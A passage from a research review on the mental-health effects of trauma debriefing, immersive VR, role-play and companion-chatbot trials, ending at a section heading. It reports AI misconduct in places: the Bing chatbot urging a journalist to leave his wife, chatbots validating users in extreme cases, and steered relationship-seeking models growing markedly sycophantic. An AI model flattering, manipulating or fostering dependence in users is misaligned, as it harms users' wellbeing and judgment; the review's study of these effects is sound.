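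That last result is the most quoted and the least reliable. About a quarter of each group had started with high scores, so the comparison is between roughly eight debriefed people and nine others. The eight also had worse injuries, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the difference shrank to the edge of statistical significance. Debriefed patients also had more pain and more chronic health problems, which may have been because they were hurt more badly, although the difference in pain remained after the same adjustment.

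### The 2006 trial of two kinds of debriefing

If debriefing does harm, it would be useful to know which part is responsible. Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, randomly assigned 236 adults in Amsterdam who had recently survived an assault or accident to one of three groups. One group reconstructed the event and their emotions in detail. Another described the facts, then learned about stress symptoms and ways of coping. The third group had no debriefing. An ethics committee allowed sessions only from two weeks after the trauma, because researchers then suspected that debriefing people too early was part of the problem.

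Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between them at any point. But among the 59 people who had started with at least two symptoms of hyperarousal, such as being easily startled or unable to sleep, those who went through the emotional debriefing had more post-traumatic symptoms at six weeks than those who had no debriefing. This difference was gone by six months.

The team also looked at people with many intrusive memories and people with strong avoidance, and found no such effect in either group. One positive result out of three could be chance. But in the Oxford trial too, debriefing worsened post-traumatic symptoms only among people who were very distressed at the start. Sijbrandij and colleagues plausibly suggest that pressing an agitated person to relive an event may keep their arousal high and disrupt how the memory is stored.

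### Why nobody noticed sooner

Most people recover from a trauma without treatment, so almost anything done in the first weeks will appear to work. In an Amsterdam study, average symptom scores after emotional debriefing fell by nearly half within six months, from 19.9 to 10.2. Scores in the group without debriefing fell almost as far, from 17.7 to 9.6. A clinic that saw only the debriefed patients could have mistaken natural recovery for an effect of the debriefing.

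The study of burn patients also shows why the timing of follow-up matters. At three months, the gap between the groups on the symptom questionnaire was small enough to be due to chance. It more than doubled over the next ten months because the control group improved while the debriefed group barely changed. The choice of measure also mattered. On the interviewer's ratings of symptom severity, the debriefed patients were already significantly worse at three months, and that gap hardly grew afterward. If debriefing harmed them, it may have done so largely by preventing recovery, which nobody could have detected without a control group.

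Patients' opinions of the debriefing didn't predict their outcomes in the burn trial either. Of those who answered, 52% called it "definitely useful", but they did no better than those who rated it less useful.

Detecting harm does not always require long follow-up. In the Oxford study, harm among the most distressed patients was already evident at four months when researchers analyzed them separately. In the Amsterdam study, a single follow-up at six months would not have detected the temporary worsening.

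### Objections to the debriefing trials

Defenders of debriefing argue that the trials tested a poor imitation of it. Its designers intended it for groups of emergency workers, who would talk for two or three hours as part of a wider program. The Oxford patients were injured civilians who got about an hour each, and the burn patients averaged 45 minutes. Rose and colleagues accept that their review cannot establish whether group debriefing helps. They mention a trial that randomly assigned 1,050 soldiers on a peacekeeping mission, in groups, to group debriefing, stress education or neither. It found no difference in outcomes, and so no sign of benefit or harm.

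The timing of the debriefing may also have been wrong. One trial in the review found far fewer symptoms in people debriefed within ten hours than in people debriefed after more than 48 hours. But everyone in the trial was debriefed, so the difference could be because late sessions did harm, early ones helped, or both.

Attrition is also a problem. Only 61 of the 106 Oxford patients took part in the three-year follow-up. Bisson excluded people who missed their debriefing, and among the rest, the odds of having post-traumatic stress disorder at 13 months were 2.93 times as high with debriefing as without it. The confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 8.80, which just includes 1, or no effect. Rose and colleagues analyzed the same trial by people's originally assigned groups and got a ratio of 2.51, with an interval from 1.24 to 5.09, which excludes 1. The result depends on how dropouts are treated,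 so the conclusion is not very secure.

The wider evidence is clearer about the lack of benefit than about harm. Rose and colleagues found 15 trials, nine of which they could pool or compare directly, and none showed that debriefing reduced post-traumatic stress disorder. They concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. *Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (Van Emmerik, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2002) pooled seven studies and found that symptoms improved by 0.47 standard deviations in people who had no intervention but by only 0.13 after the standard form of debriefing, though the confidence intervals overlap. We can reasonably be confident that a single debriefing doesn't prevent the disorder. Harm to the most distressed people is a serious possibility, but the small trials so far have not proved it.

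Debriefing and exposure therapy both ask people to revisit something frightening, but their results are very different. Rose and colleagues suggest that one session of debriefing may stir up distress without giving it time to subside. Debriefing also went to everyone, including people who would have recovered without help and might have done better not thinking about the event for a while. Several trials have found benefits from four or five sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy for people who already had acute stress disorder. Choosing the right people and repeating the sessions may matter more than whether someone talks about the trauma.

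### Trauma films and the week after

Researchers can't ethically traumatize people, so since the 1960s they have shown healthy volunteers distressing films instead. A typical film shows the aftermath of real car crashes. The volunteers then keep a diary at home of intrusive memories, which are moments from the film that come to mind uninvited as images, sounds or bodily sensations. Most volunteers have at least one. Clark and Mackay (2015), in *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, cite an average of about five or six over the following week, based on 16 studies with 458 participants.

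The diaries are imperfect because people forget to fill them in and some encounter more reminders than others. *Intrusive Memories of Trauma in the Laboratory* (Lau-Zhu, Holmes and Porcheret, 2018) reviews ways to count the memories under supervision. In one study, volunteers rested for five minutes and lifted a finger whenever an image from the film came back. The two methods can give different results. Volunteers who took nicotine before a film had more intrusive memories in the laboratory shortly afterward than those who took a placebo, but they didn't record more in their diaries over the next week.

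In one experiment, volunteers who recalled a film and then played Tetris had fewer intrusive memories than others, and similar procedures later helped patients after real road accidents. Such experiments also show that a healthy adult can watch something on a screen for a short time and have involuntary memories of it for days. However, five or six brief memories in a week are not a disorder, and a horror role-play might well leave a few in someone who enjoyed it.

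Much less is known about what happens after that week. In *A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing*, 64 students watched a video of paramedics attending to injured and dead crash victims. Half then had a group debriefing, while the other half talked among themselves over tea and biscuits. A month later, the groups did not differ in distress or trauma symptoms. Because both groups saw the video, the comparison cannot show whether the video itself had any lasting effect.

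The longer-term evidence comes from news coverage. Clark and Mackay cite research in which people who repeatedly watched images of the September 11 attacks had more post-traumatic symptoms two to three years later, mainly if they had watched for more than four hours a day in the first week. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, people who took in about six hours of coverage a day reported more acute stress two to four weeks later than people who had been at the scene or otherwise directly exposed. But nobody assigned these people to watch, and anxious people may have been unable to turn the television off. The attacks were also real events that could have happened again. Neither concern applies to a volunteer watching a film in a laboratory. Someone who keeps returning to a violent role-play may well be anxious and unable to stop, but probably isn't reacting to a real event that could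 happen again.

Unlike film viewers, chatbot users can change what happens, for example by rewriting the scene or making the attacker apologize. That control might protect them. But a character who uses their name and responds to what they say could be harder to forget than a stranger in a film of a car crash.

### AVATAR therapy

AVATAR therapy is the closest clinical parallel to a deliberately painful conversation with a simulated person. It treats people with psychosis who hear distressing voices. The patient and therapist create an avatar, with a digital face and voice, to represent the voice the patient hears. *Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices* describes a three-way dialogue between patient, avatar and therapist. At first, the avatar is hostile and the patient practices standing up to it. Later it backs down, and the conversation turns to the patient's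 concerns, such as what they believe about the voice.

In the first large trial of AVATAR therapy, patients who received it were less distressed at 12 weeks than patients who had supportive counseling. *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* reports that the AVATAR group's gains lasted to 24 weeks, but that the counseling group kept improving and caught up. At 12 weeks, seven AVATAR patients and two counseling patients had heard no voices for a week. By 24 weeks, the numbers were eight and six. AVATAR therapy therefore seems to have worked faster, but may not have left patients better off by 24 weeks. Serious problems were about equally common in both groups. Five AVATAR patients and seven counseling patients went into hospital, and one AVATAR patient and two counseling patients had a severe deterioration in their physical or mental health.

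A larger trial, reported in *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*, randomly assigned 345 people to usual care alone or to usual care plus a brief or extended form of the therapy. When treatment ended at 16 weeks, distress was lower than with usual care alone by 0.38 standard deviations for the brief form and 0.58 for the extended form. At 28 weeks, the differences had shrunk to 0.22 and 0.38, and neither was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the extended form ran from −0.21 to 0.98, so the trial did not establish whether the benefit lasted.

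Other measurements are more encouraging. Some of the same patients also answered questionnaires on their phones during everyday life. According to *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life*, those who had the extended form still reported less distress from their voices at 28 weeks, although they heard them just as often. The 200 people in that analysis answered only about 40% of the questionnaires. *AVATAR therapy for medication-resistant auditory hallucination in patients with psychosis*, a meta-analysis, found a slightlarger effect on the severity of voices three months after treatment than at its end. Overall, the benefits probably last a few months for some patients, but longer follow-up is needed to know whether they last beyond that.

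These trials show that vulnerable people can face a simulated tormentor repeatedly without an obvious rise in serious harm. But the therapist decides how hostile the avatar is and when it gives way. A general-purpose chatbot has no instructions to limit or end a character's hostility unless someone writes them, and a companion app might keep a character cruel for as long as the user continues the conversation.

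### Direct evidence on AI-simulated trauma

The first direct evidence comes from the two Dutch women who confronted deepfakes of their abusers, and the planned trial with ten patients will add to it. A therapist speaks through the deepfake, so the results will apply to supervised treatment with an AI-generated face, not to cases where a language model generates the abuser's lines.

Bhat's survey of Character.AI users describes people who act out such scenes alone, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether anyone recovered more slowly than they otherwise would have. The burn trial suggested this kind of harm, which users would have difficulty noticing in themselves.

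Until better studies exist, any estimate of the risk has to rely on related research, and the risk depends on the person. A healthy adult who role-plays a kidnapping for excitement is most like the film volunteers, and might have a few unwelcome images during the following week. A woman who was assaulted on Saturday, can't sleep and asks a chatbot on Monday to take her through it again is much closer to the debriefed patients who did worst. She may also find the conversation a relief and go back to it every night. That would give her the repetition of exposure therapy without an assessment beforehand or anyone to notice if she wasn't getting better.

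## Immersion, role-play and feelings of unreality

Virtual reality and role-play with a chatbot can be more immersive than a trauma film because they absorb more of a person's senses or attention. Volunteers can look away from a film, but a scene in a virtual reality headset surrounds the viewer, and in a role-play the user takes part in the scene. The resulting feeling of being there is called presence. Few studies have tested the common assumption that more immersive experiences have larger effects afterward.

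### How immersion could carry an effect out of the session

Immersion can strengthen emotion. On a virtual ledge, people's hearts speed up even though they know they are standing on a flat floor. *Presence Is Reality* (Singleton and Fotopoulou, 2026) quotes one explanation, that the brain and body react to the drop before slower reasoning catches up. A strong fear may take longer to subside than a weak one, and people tend to remember it better.

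Memories of these interactions could also cause trouble, since people sometimes remember an event but forget its source. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that teenagers had probably written, and found that some users did not always clearly separate their memories of chats from memories of offline events. A boy who vaguely remembers a companion's promise as a friend's might act on it weeks later.

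In role-play, the user also identifies with a character. A user who plays a frightened hostage has to work out what the hostage would feel and put it into words, and may still feel some of it afterwards. Virtual reality can also disturb people's awareness of their own bodies and surroundings, and researchers have studied this more carefully than the other possible effects.

### Depersonalization and derealization

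Depersonalization is a feeling of being detached from oneself. People may feel as if they are watching themselves from outside, or as if their hands belong to someone else. Derealization is a similar feeling about the surroundings, which may seem foggy, flat or staged. People who have these feelings usually still know what is real. *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder* (Gatus, Jamieson and Stevenson, 2022) explains that brief episodes often pass without treatment, while chronic ones can last for years.

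Researchers at the University of Bonn found forum posts in which gamers blamed virtual reality for feelings of unreality, so they ran a randomized trial. In *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization*, Dolan (2022) reports that 80 people without psychiatric or neurological disorders played the fantasy game Skyrim for half an hour. According to VR Room's *Study shows* (2022), 40 wore a headset and 40 used an ordinary monitor. All completed the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale just before and just after playing, then again one day and one week later.

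Scores tended to rise in both groups immediately after the game, and they rose more with the headset. The symptoms were mild and not clinically significant. Neither group showed a lasting increase at one day or one week.

The monitor group also felt slightly unreal after playing. Without that comparison, the headset would have seemed to cause an effect that half an hour of any absorbing game might produce. The trial can't show how quickly the feelings faded, because nobody answered the questions again until the next day. *Virtual reality training of lucid dreaming* reports that several of its participants, who were new to virtual reality, described mild to moderate dissociation that typically lasted one to two hours.

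The trial was also small. With 40 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so a modest lasting effect could have gone unnoticed. A rare effect could also have been missed, because if one player in 50 developed lasting symptoms, there would be about a 45% chance that none of the 40 headset users would have them.

Other experiments confirm the immediate effect but don't show how long it lasts. In *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation* (2018), 25 healthy people wore a headset that showed them live video of themselves from a camera in front of them. Their dissociation scores rose, mainly for depersonalization, but the study had no control group or follow-up.

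*Immersive Virtual Reality Gameplay Alters Embodiment, Time Perception, and States of Consciousness* (De Pisapia, Polo and Signorelli, 2026) compared three levels of immersion. Participants played the same 35-minute section of Half-Life: Alyx at a desktop computer, in a headset, or in a headset while walking on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. Afterward, both headset groups scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the desktop group on "positive depersonalization", a pleasant form of depersonalization. The treadmill made almost no difference to this score.

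Those results cover only the 72 people with usable data. Eleven of the 37 people assigned to the headset alone quit because of nausea, dizziness or similar symptoms. Five of the 31 on the treadmill quit for the same reasons, and nobody at a desktop did. If the people who felt sick would also have had the most unpleasant feelings of unreality, the experiment did not record those feelings.

### What a survey of current users can miss

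Half an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence about the effects of months of use at home. *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications* (Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann, 2023) surveyed 754 users about the previous six months. After allowing for other factors, it found no linear relationship between time spent in virtual reality and symptoms. Symptoms were more common among younger women, newer users, people who had longer sessions, and people who felt more strongly that the virtual body was their own.

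Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann conclude that common virtual reality experiences don't cause long-term symptoms in most users. Their sample is large enough to make a strong overall relationship between use and symptoms unlikely among current users. But a sample of current users misses people who had a bad experience and sold their headsets. Suppose 1,000 people buy a headset, 50 develop lasting feelings of unreality, and 45 of those 50 stop using it. If everyone else continues, a survey of current users will find symptoms in 5 of 955 people, or 0.5%, although 5% of buyers developed them.

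Newer users may have had more symptoms because people get used to virtual reality, or because those who don't get used to it quit. Others may use it less when they feel strange, which would make heavy use look safer than it is. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to recruit people when they buy a headset and keep questioning them even if they stop using it.

### Role-play without AI

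People were playing intense characters together long before chatbots. In live-action role-play, or larp, players act out a story in person, sometimes for a weekend. In tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, they mostly describe what their characters do. Players use the word "bleed" for feelings that cross between player and character. A woman who is angry about work may play a harsher queen than she intended, and a man whose character was betrayed may still feel cool toward the traitor's player days later. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) notes that bleed can be positive when the feelings are positive, and that larps have safety protocols.

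Many role-playing groups agree on a word or signal that stops a scene at once. Some tabletop groups put a card on the table that anyone can touch to skip something upsetting. Afterward, players may take off a piece of costume, talk about the character as "she" instead of "I", or sit down together to discuss what happened. These customs mark where the fiction ends and give players a chance to notice that someone is upset.

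The evidence about bleed comes largely from players and designers describing their own games. It is good evidence that bleed happens and that some players value it, but it can't establish how often bleed causes distress a month later. The popularity of customs such as the post-game debrief doesn't show that they work, either. Psychological debriefing was also popular, and it did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. A larp debrief has a more modest aim, though, and would be fairly easy to test. Organizers could randomly assign some games to end with a debrief and others to end with a meal, then question all the players a week and a month later.

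### Can text alone be immersive enough?

In February 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours chatting with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it went back to sounding like a search engine. Roose was deeply unsettled afterward, a reaction that Roine and colleagues liken to bleed.

Roine and colleagues compare chatbots with human players in improvised theater and larp, who accept what others offer and build on it but also create tension by resisting. Chatbots tend to validate the user in every reply, a pattern the paper calls "yes, and yes". Human players also get tired and stop. Most of the users in the paper's cases didn't think they were role-playing, so they had no role to step out of. The paper is a close reading of extreme cases, including delusions and suicides, so it can't show how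 often milder conversations have any effect.

The Reddit posts also suggest that text alone can stir strong feelings. Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. But their search favored posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and a language model estimated which authors were teenagers, so the posts cannot show how common such feelings are.

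Experiments that vary how a chatbot appears would be more informative, but little evidence from them is available. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Shaphali Gupta and colleagues with 350 university students. The chatbot was either emotionally intelligent or robotic, and appeared either as text or in augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the user's surroundings. With the emotionally intelligent version, augmented reality led to more closeness and better psychological well-being, but also to a steeper drop in the desire for offline relationships.

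However, the students were responding to imagined scenarios. Those in the augmented reality groups watched a video and pictured the chatbot sitting beside them. Their answers show how people expect such a companion to affect them, which may be quite different from how it affects them after a month of use. Fang and colleagues had people use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or by voice, which is a better test of whether voice matters.

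Whether the virtual reality findings apply to text depends on the effect. Feelings of unreality seem to be linked to the body. They were more common among survey respondents who felt they inhabited a virtual body, and the 2018 pilot produced them by showing people their own bodies from outside. A text chatbot doesn't change how users see their hands or the room, so the headset experiments give little reason to expect it to cause depersonalization. Text could still affect emotion and memory, since some theories of presence put more weight on imagination, empathy and absorption than on realistic images, and a novel can make people cry. Those effects need their own follow-up studies in text, because a reassuring result from a headset study doesn't show that text is safe.

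### Does more immersion mean more lasting harm?

In suicide research, *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* (Huang, Funsch and colleagues, 2021) reports a much harsher test than Skyrim. The study followed up 287 students who had been randomly assigned to either neutral virtual reality scenes or realistic first-person scenes in which they could act out a suicide. About 21 months after the experiment, 159 of them (55%) completed a survey.

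The groups had almost identical scores for psychological symptoms, 24.7 after the suicide scenes and 25.2 after the neutral ones, on a scale from 18 to 90. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from scores about 0.37 standard deviations lower after the suicide scenes to 0.25 higher, so a large average harm is unlikely. The effect on rare outcomes is less certain. Four of the 79 students who had seen the suicide scenes reported serious suicidal thoughts since the session, compared with two of the 80 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody in either group had planned or attempted suicide.

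Every session ended with a procedure to lift the students' mood and an assessment of their suicide risk, neither of which a person alone with a headset or a chatbot gets. Both groups wore headsets, so the experiment tested the effect of disturbing content, not immersion. The Skyrim trial compared two levels of immersion, but its content was fairly ordinary. A better test of the assumption would present the same frightening scene as text, as voice and in virtual reality, with follow-up questions a month later.

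Singleton and Fotopoulou go further than these results and infer that virtual events do not have the same lasting effects as real ones. They base this on a lack of evidence, apart from some case reports and clinical studies, that simulated traumas in virtual reality cause lasting problems such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Their inference is plausible, because people know they can take the headset off. But the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because so few studies have followed people for long.

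More immersion isn't reliably better, even when therapists use it to help people. *Facing fears in virtual worlds*, a review of virtual reality therapy for children and adolescents, reports that those who felt more present were more anxious during sessions, but presence did not significantly influence how much their test anxiety or general anxiety changed. Parsons (2021), in *Ethical Challenges of Using Virtual Environments in the Assessment and Treatment*, cites a trial of 162 soldiers in which talk-based exposure therapy relieved trauma symptoms more than the virtual reality version did at three and six months. How intense a session feels is therefore a poor guide to its lasting effects.

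None of this rules out harm to particular people. *Body-technology interfaces* discusses a proposed "virtual depersonalization disorder", in which someone comes to feel that their physical body is foreign or inadequate after spending a long time in a virtual one. The idea is theoretical, not an established diagnosis, but if the disorder exists, it would be unlikely to appear in a single half-hour session. Parsons is more concerned about people who already tend to dissociate.

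People with psychosis may also react differently. In *Exploring interaction with environmental affordances in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using virtual reality*, most patients had neutral or positive experiences, and several found the game fun. Three connected the game to their psychosis. One, who believed in a parasitic alien, felt that virtual reality had thinned "the boundary between me and my alien friend". The Skyrim trial excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder, so it could not have detected a reaction like that.

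## Trials that assign people to use AI

Several teams have run randomized trials in which people talk to a chatbot for weeks. Almost all of them test ordinary conversation for a few minutes a day rather than frightening scenes or long role-play, and many participants are paid volunteers who had not been looking for a chatbot companion. Still, these trials are the best evidence on whether chatbots change how lonely, attached or well people feel. The conclusions each trial can support depend on what the researchers assigned at random.

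### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes of conversation with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one. They either chose their own topics or received a daily prompt, which was personal for some groups (such as what they were most grateful for) and impersonal for others (such as how history shaped technology).

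On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also spent less time with other people. Because all nine groups used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change, and the team acknowledges that holidays or the time of year could explain both. The trial can still compare voice with text, or personal topics with impersonal ones.

Even the results of those comparisons differ between versions of the paper. In the first, from March 2025, people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. The October 2025 revision reports no significant effects of the assigned modes or topics.

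The earlier analysis was weakened by adjusting for how long people talked each day, because the mode itself affected how long they talked. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while those with the expressive voice averaged 6.16. The adjustment therefore compares someone who typed for six minutes a day, and was unusually keen for their group, with a typical user of the expressive voice. Those two people probably differed before the trial began, so comparing them loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

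The finding that remained after the revision is that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Daily use ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes. In the first version, those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others, even after adjusting for their starting scores.

The link between longer use and greater loneliness and dependence is correlational, even though it comes from a randomized trial. The mode and topic were assigned at random, but participants decided how long to talk. A woman whose roommate moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day won't help, because she wasn't lonely then. The problem is worse for dependence, since people who feel they need a chatbot will spend more time with it. Long conversations may also do harm by taking up time people would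 have spent with friends, but the trial can't separate that effect from the other explanations.

A trial could test the effect of heavier use by randomly assigning some people to talk to an AI for five minutes a day and others for 30. Some would ignore the instruction, so the researchers would have to compare the two groups as assigned, including everyone regardless of how long they actually talked.

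### Setting the dose with a steering vector

Kirk and colleagues instead varied how strongly the chatbot tried to build a relationship with the user, while keeping the conversations roughly equal in length.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond to styles of behavior. A steering vector is a list of numbers that points in one of those directions, and adding it to the activations pushes the model's replies that way:

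h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the steering vector, and h′ is what the model passes to the next layer. The multiplier λ sets the dose. When λ is zero, the model behaves as usual. A positive value makes it warmer and more personal, and a negative value makes it more distant.

To find v, the team had language models write thousands of test cases, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. A training procedure then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more probable. The team used the 31st layer of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and chose five doses for the trials: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

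Users can undo instructions that tell a chatbot to be warm or distant, though instructions are simpler than steering. In tests with simulated users, requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends" shifted the behavior of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 for the steered model. The test used steering doses of −1.5 and 1.5, stronger than any in the trials, so trial participants may have influenced the model a little more than this result suggests.

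A steering vector can also change more than its designers intend. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's average score on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 37% to 89%. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but people who got a friendlier chatbot almost certainly got a more sycophantic one too. The trials therefore can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

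### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

The larger of the two main trials began with 2,028 UK adults, 1,996 of whom had at least one conversation. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomized the dose, whether participants discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of those who started, 91% completed the final session, and dropout rates were similar across doses. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session.

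Relationship-seeking chatbots were more appealing at first, but their appeal declined over the month. Separation distress grew, as measured by weekly ratings of how far participants agreed that they felt sad that their conversations with the AI were finished. Meanwhile, their ratings of feeling understood and connected fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale across all doses, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

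Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A smoker may crave cigarettes long after they stop giving much pleasure. Participants also knew the study was ending, which may explain part of the rise in distress. It can't explain differences between the randomly assigned doses, because it applied to everyone.

Enjoyment and attachment both peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot rather than the most relationship-seeking one, perhaps because the strongest version seemed overdone. A trial that compared only the most and least relationship-seeking versions would probably have underestimated how attached people can become. If companies adjust their products to what users enjoy, those products are also more likely to end up near the peak than at an extreme.

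By the last session, people who had talked to relationship-seeking chatbots were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. Emotional conversations increased this inclination by about 7 points. The relationship-seeking chatbots also strengthened the belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points, although most participants remained doubtful. Because these changes affect what people want and believe, someone who agrees to continue may no longer be judging by the standards they started with.

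### The goodbye task

Each study ended with a goodbye task. The team told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more.

About 44% of participants said goodbye after four weeks, compared with 28% after a single session. Those who said goodbye averaged 66 out of 100 for separation distress, compared with 36 for those who left without doing so, so the task seems to measure something about attachment. The rise from 28% to 44% is weaker evidence that repeated use causes attachment, because participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

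People can also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the average difference in goodbyes between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was not significant. The team suspects that people said goodbye to the coldest version to see how such a businesslike system would respond. Of those who did, 16% felt more negative about it afterward, compared with at most 3.5% at any other level of relationship-seeking.

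### Number needed to harm

To estimate how many individuals became more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less, which averages don't show, the team calculated each person's trends in liking and separation distress. Liking fell while distress rose in 23% of participants, which the team describes as a pattern of dependency. Both rose in 45%, both fell in 19%, and liking rose while distress fell in 13%.

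That label overstates what the classification measures. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their distress rose from 10 to 11. If both trends were random and unrelated, about a quarter of people would show the pattern, so the 23% figure does not measure how many people were becoming dependent. The difference between randomly assigned groups is more informative, because random trends should affect every group about equally.

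Epidemiologists often express such a difference as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must have an exposure for one more of them to have the bad outcome. Suppose that 21% of people with relationship-avoiding chatbots show the pattern, and that relationship-seeking chatbots multiply the odds by 1.28. Odds are the share of people who have an outcome divided by the share who don't, so the calculation is:

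- Odds with a relationship-avoiding chatbot: 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266
- Odds with a relationship-seeking chatbot: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340
- Share with a relationship-seeking chatbot: 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%
- Number needed to harm: 1 ÷ (0.254 − 0.210) ≈ 23

For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, about one more would show the pattern. The odds ratio differs slightly between versions of the paper, and a value of 1.32 would give one in 20. The version with that value also reports a number needed to harm of 12 for people who discussed their emotions with a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a distant one.

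The odds rose by 28%, but the share of people affected rose from 21% to 25.4%, a relative increase of about 21%. Readers often confuse these two measures. The trial's number needed to harm, 23, also depends on how common the outcome was to begin with. If only 2% of people had shown the pattern with a distant chatbot, the same odds ratio would mean one extra case per 183 people. The figure of 23 therefore can't be applied to a rarer and more serious problem, such as losing a job because of compulsive use.

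### Effects on psychological health

After four weeks, the team found no difference in emotional or social health. Mood rose by only about 3 points on a 100-point scale after conversations with relationship-seeking chatbots, and this increase shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation may have had a small effect. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.17). To find out whether the emotional conversations had done a little harm or the political ones a little good, the team compared both groups with people from the single-session trial. The political group appeared to have better emotional health than those people, while the emotional group's was about the same. The team suggests that talking about emotions with AI may replace something more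 useful.

The evidence for that suggestion is weak. Participants were not randomly divided between the two trials, and the printed figures are inconsistent. One version of the paper reports a gain of 0.16 standard deviations from political conversations. Another reports 0.09, with a confidence interval that isn't centered on the estimate, as it should be in this kind of analysis. The version with the larger gain has the same problem in its result for emotional conversations, where the interval from −0.07 to 0.10 isn't centered on the estimate of −0.01. These errors may be small, but they matter because the effects are also small.

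The trial found no group that the companion-like features affected more than others. Heavy AI users and people who already liked the idea of a warm chatbot became more attached whichever version they used. The team ran 104 tests for such differences between groups, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. These tests need very large samples, though, so this is weaker evidence than the overall null result on health.

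### Replika compared with word games

All the participants in the UK trials talked to an AI, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a comparison group that played word games instead. The study randomly assigned 183 adults either to text with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games are a good comparison because both tasks involve typing alone on a device, with something new each day and small rewards for coming back. Any difference between the groups is therefore more likely to be due to the conversation itself.

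Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but Replika could still have helped or harmed people slightly.

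One difference was that after one and two weeks, the Replika group felt more need for company, support or someone to talk to, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 among the puzzle players. By the last day, the difference was no longer significant. Replika may have briefly made people want more human contact, which would benefit someone with friends to call. Or the puzzles may have taken the players' minds off company.

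People who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their scores on the social health questionnaire changed no more than other participants' did. Participants judged for themselves how human Replika seemed, so randomization doesn't rule out other explanations for the link. For example, people inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may also be inclined to credit it with improving their friendships.

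Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group reported whether they had carried on. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had used it again and 6 (9%) were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had gone on playing and 26 (40%) still played. Replika was therefore less habit-forming than a word game for people who hadn't sought out a companion. This is weak evidence about people who download Replika because they are lonely, who may respond to it quite differently.

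Guingrich and Graziano also describe two smaller studies. In one, Chandra and colleagues followed 149 people for five weeks and encouraged some of them to use chatbots for personal conversations. Those people grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. In the other, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and found it less appealing over time. That study had no control group, but its result resembles the decline in enjoyment in the UK trial.

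### Flattering advice and satisfaction with other people

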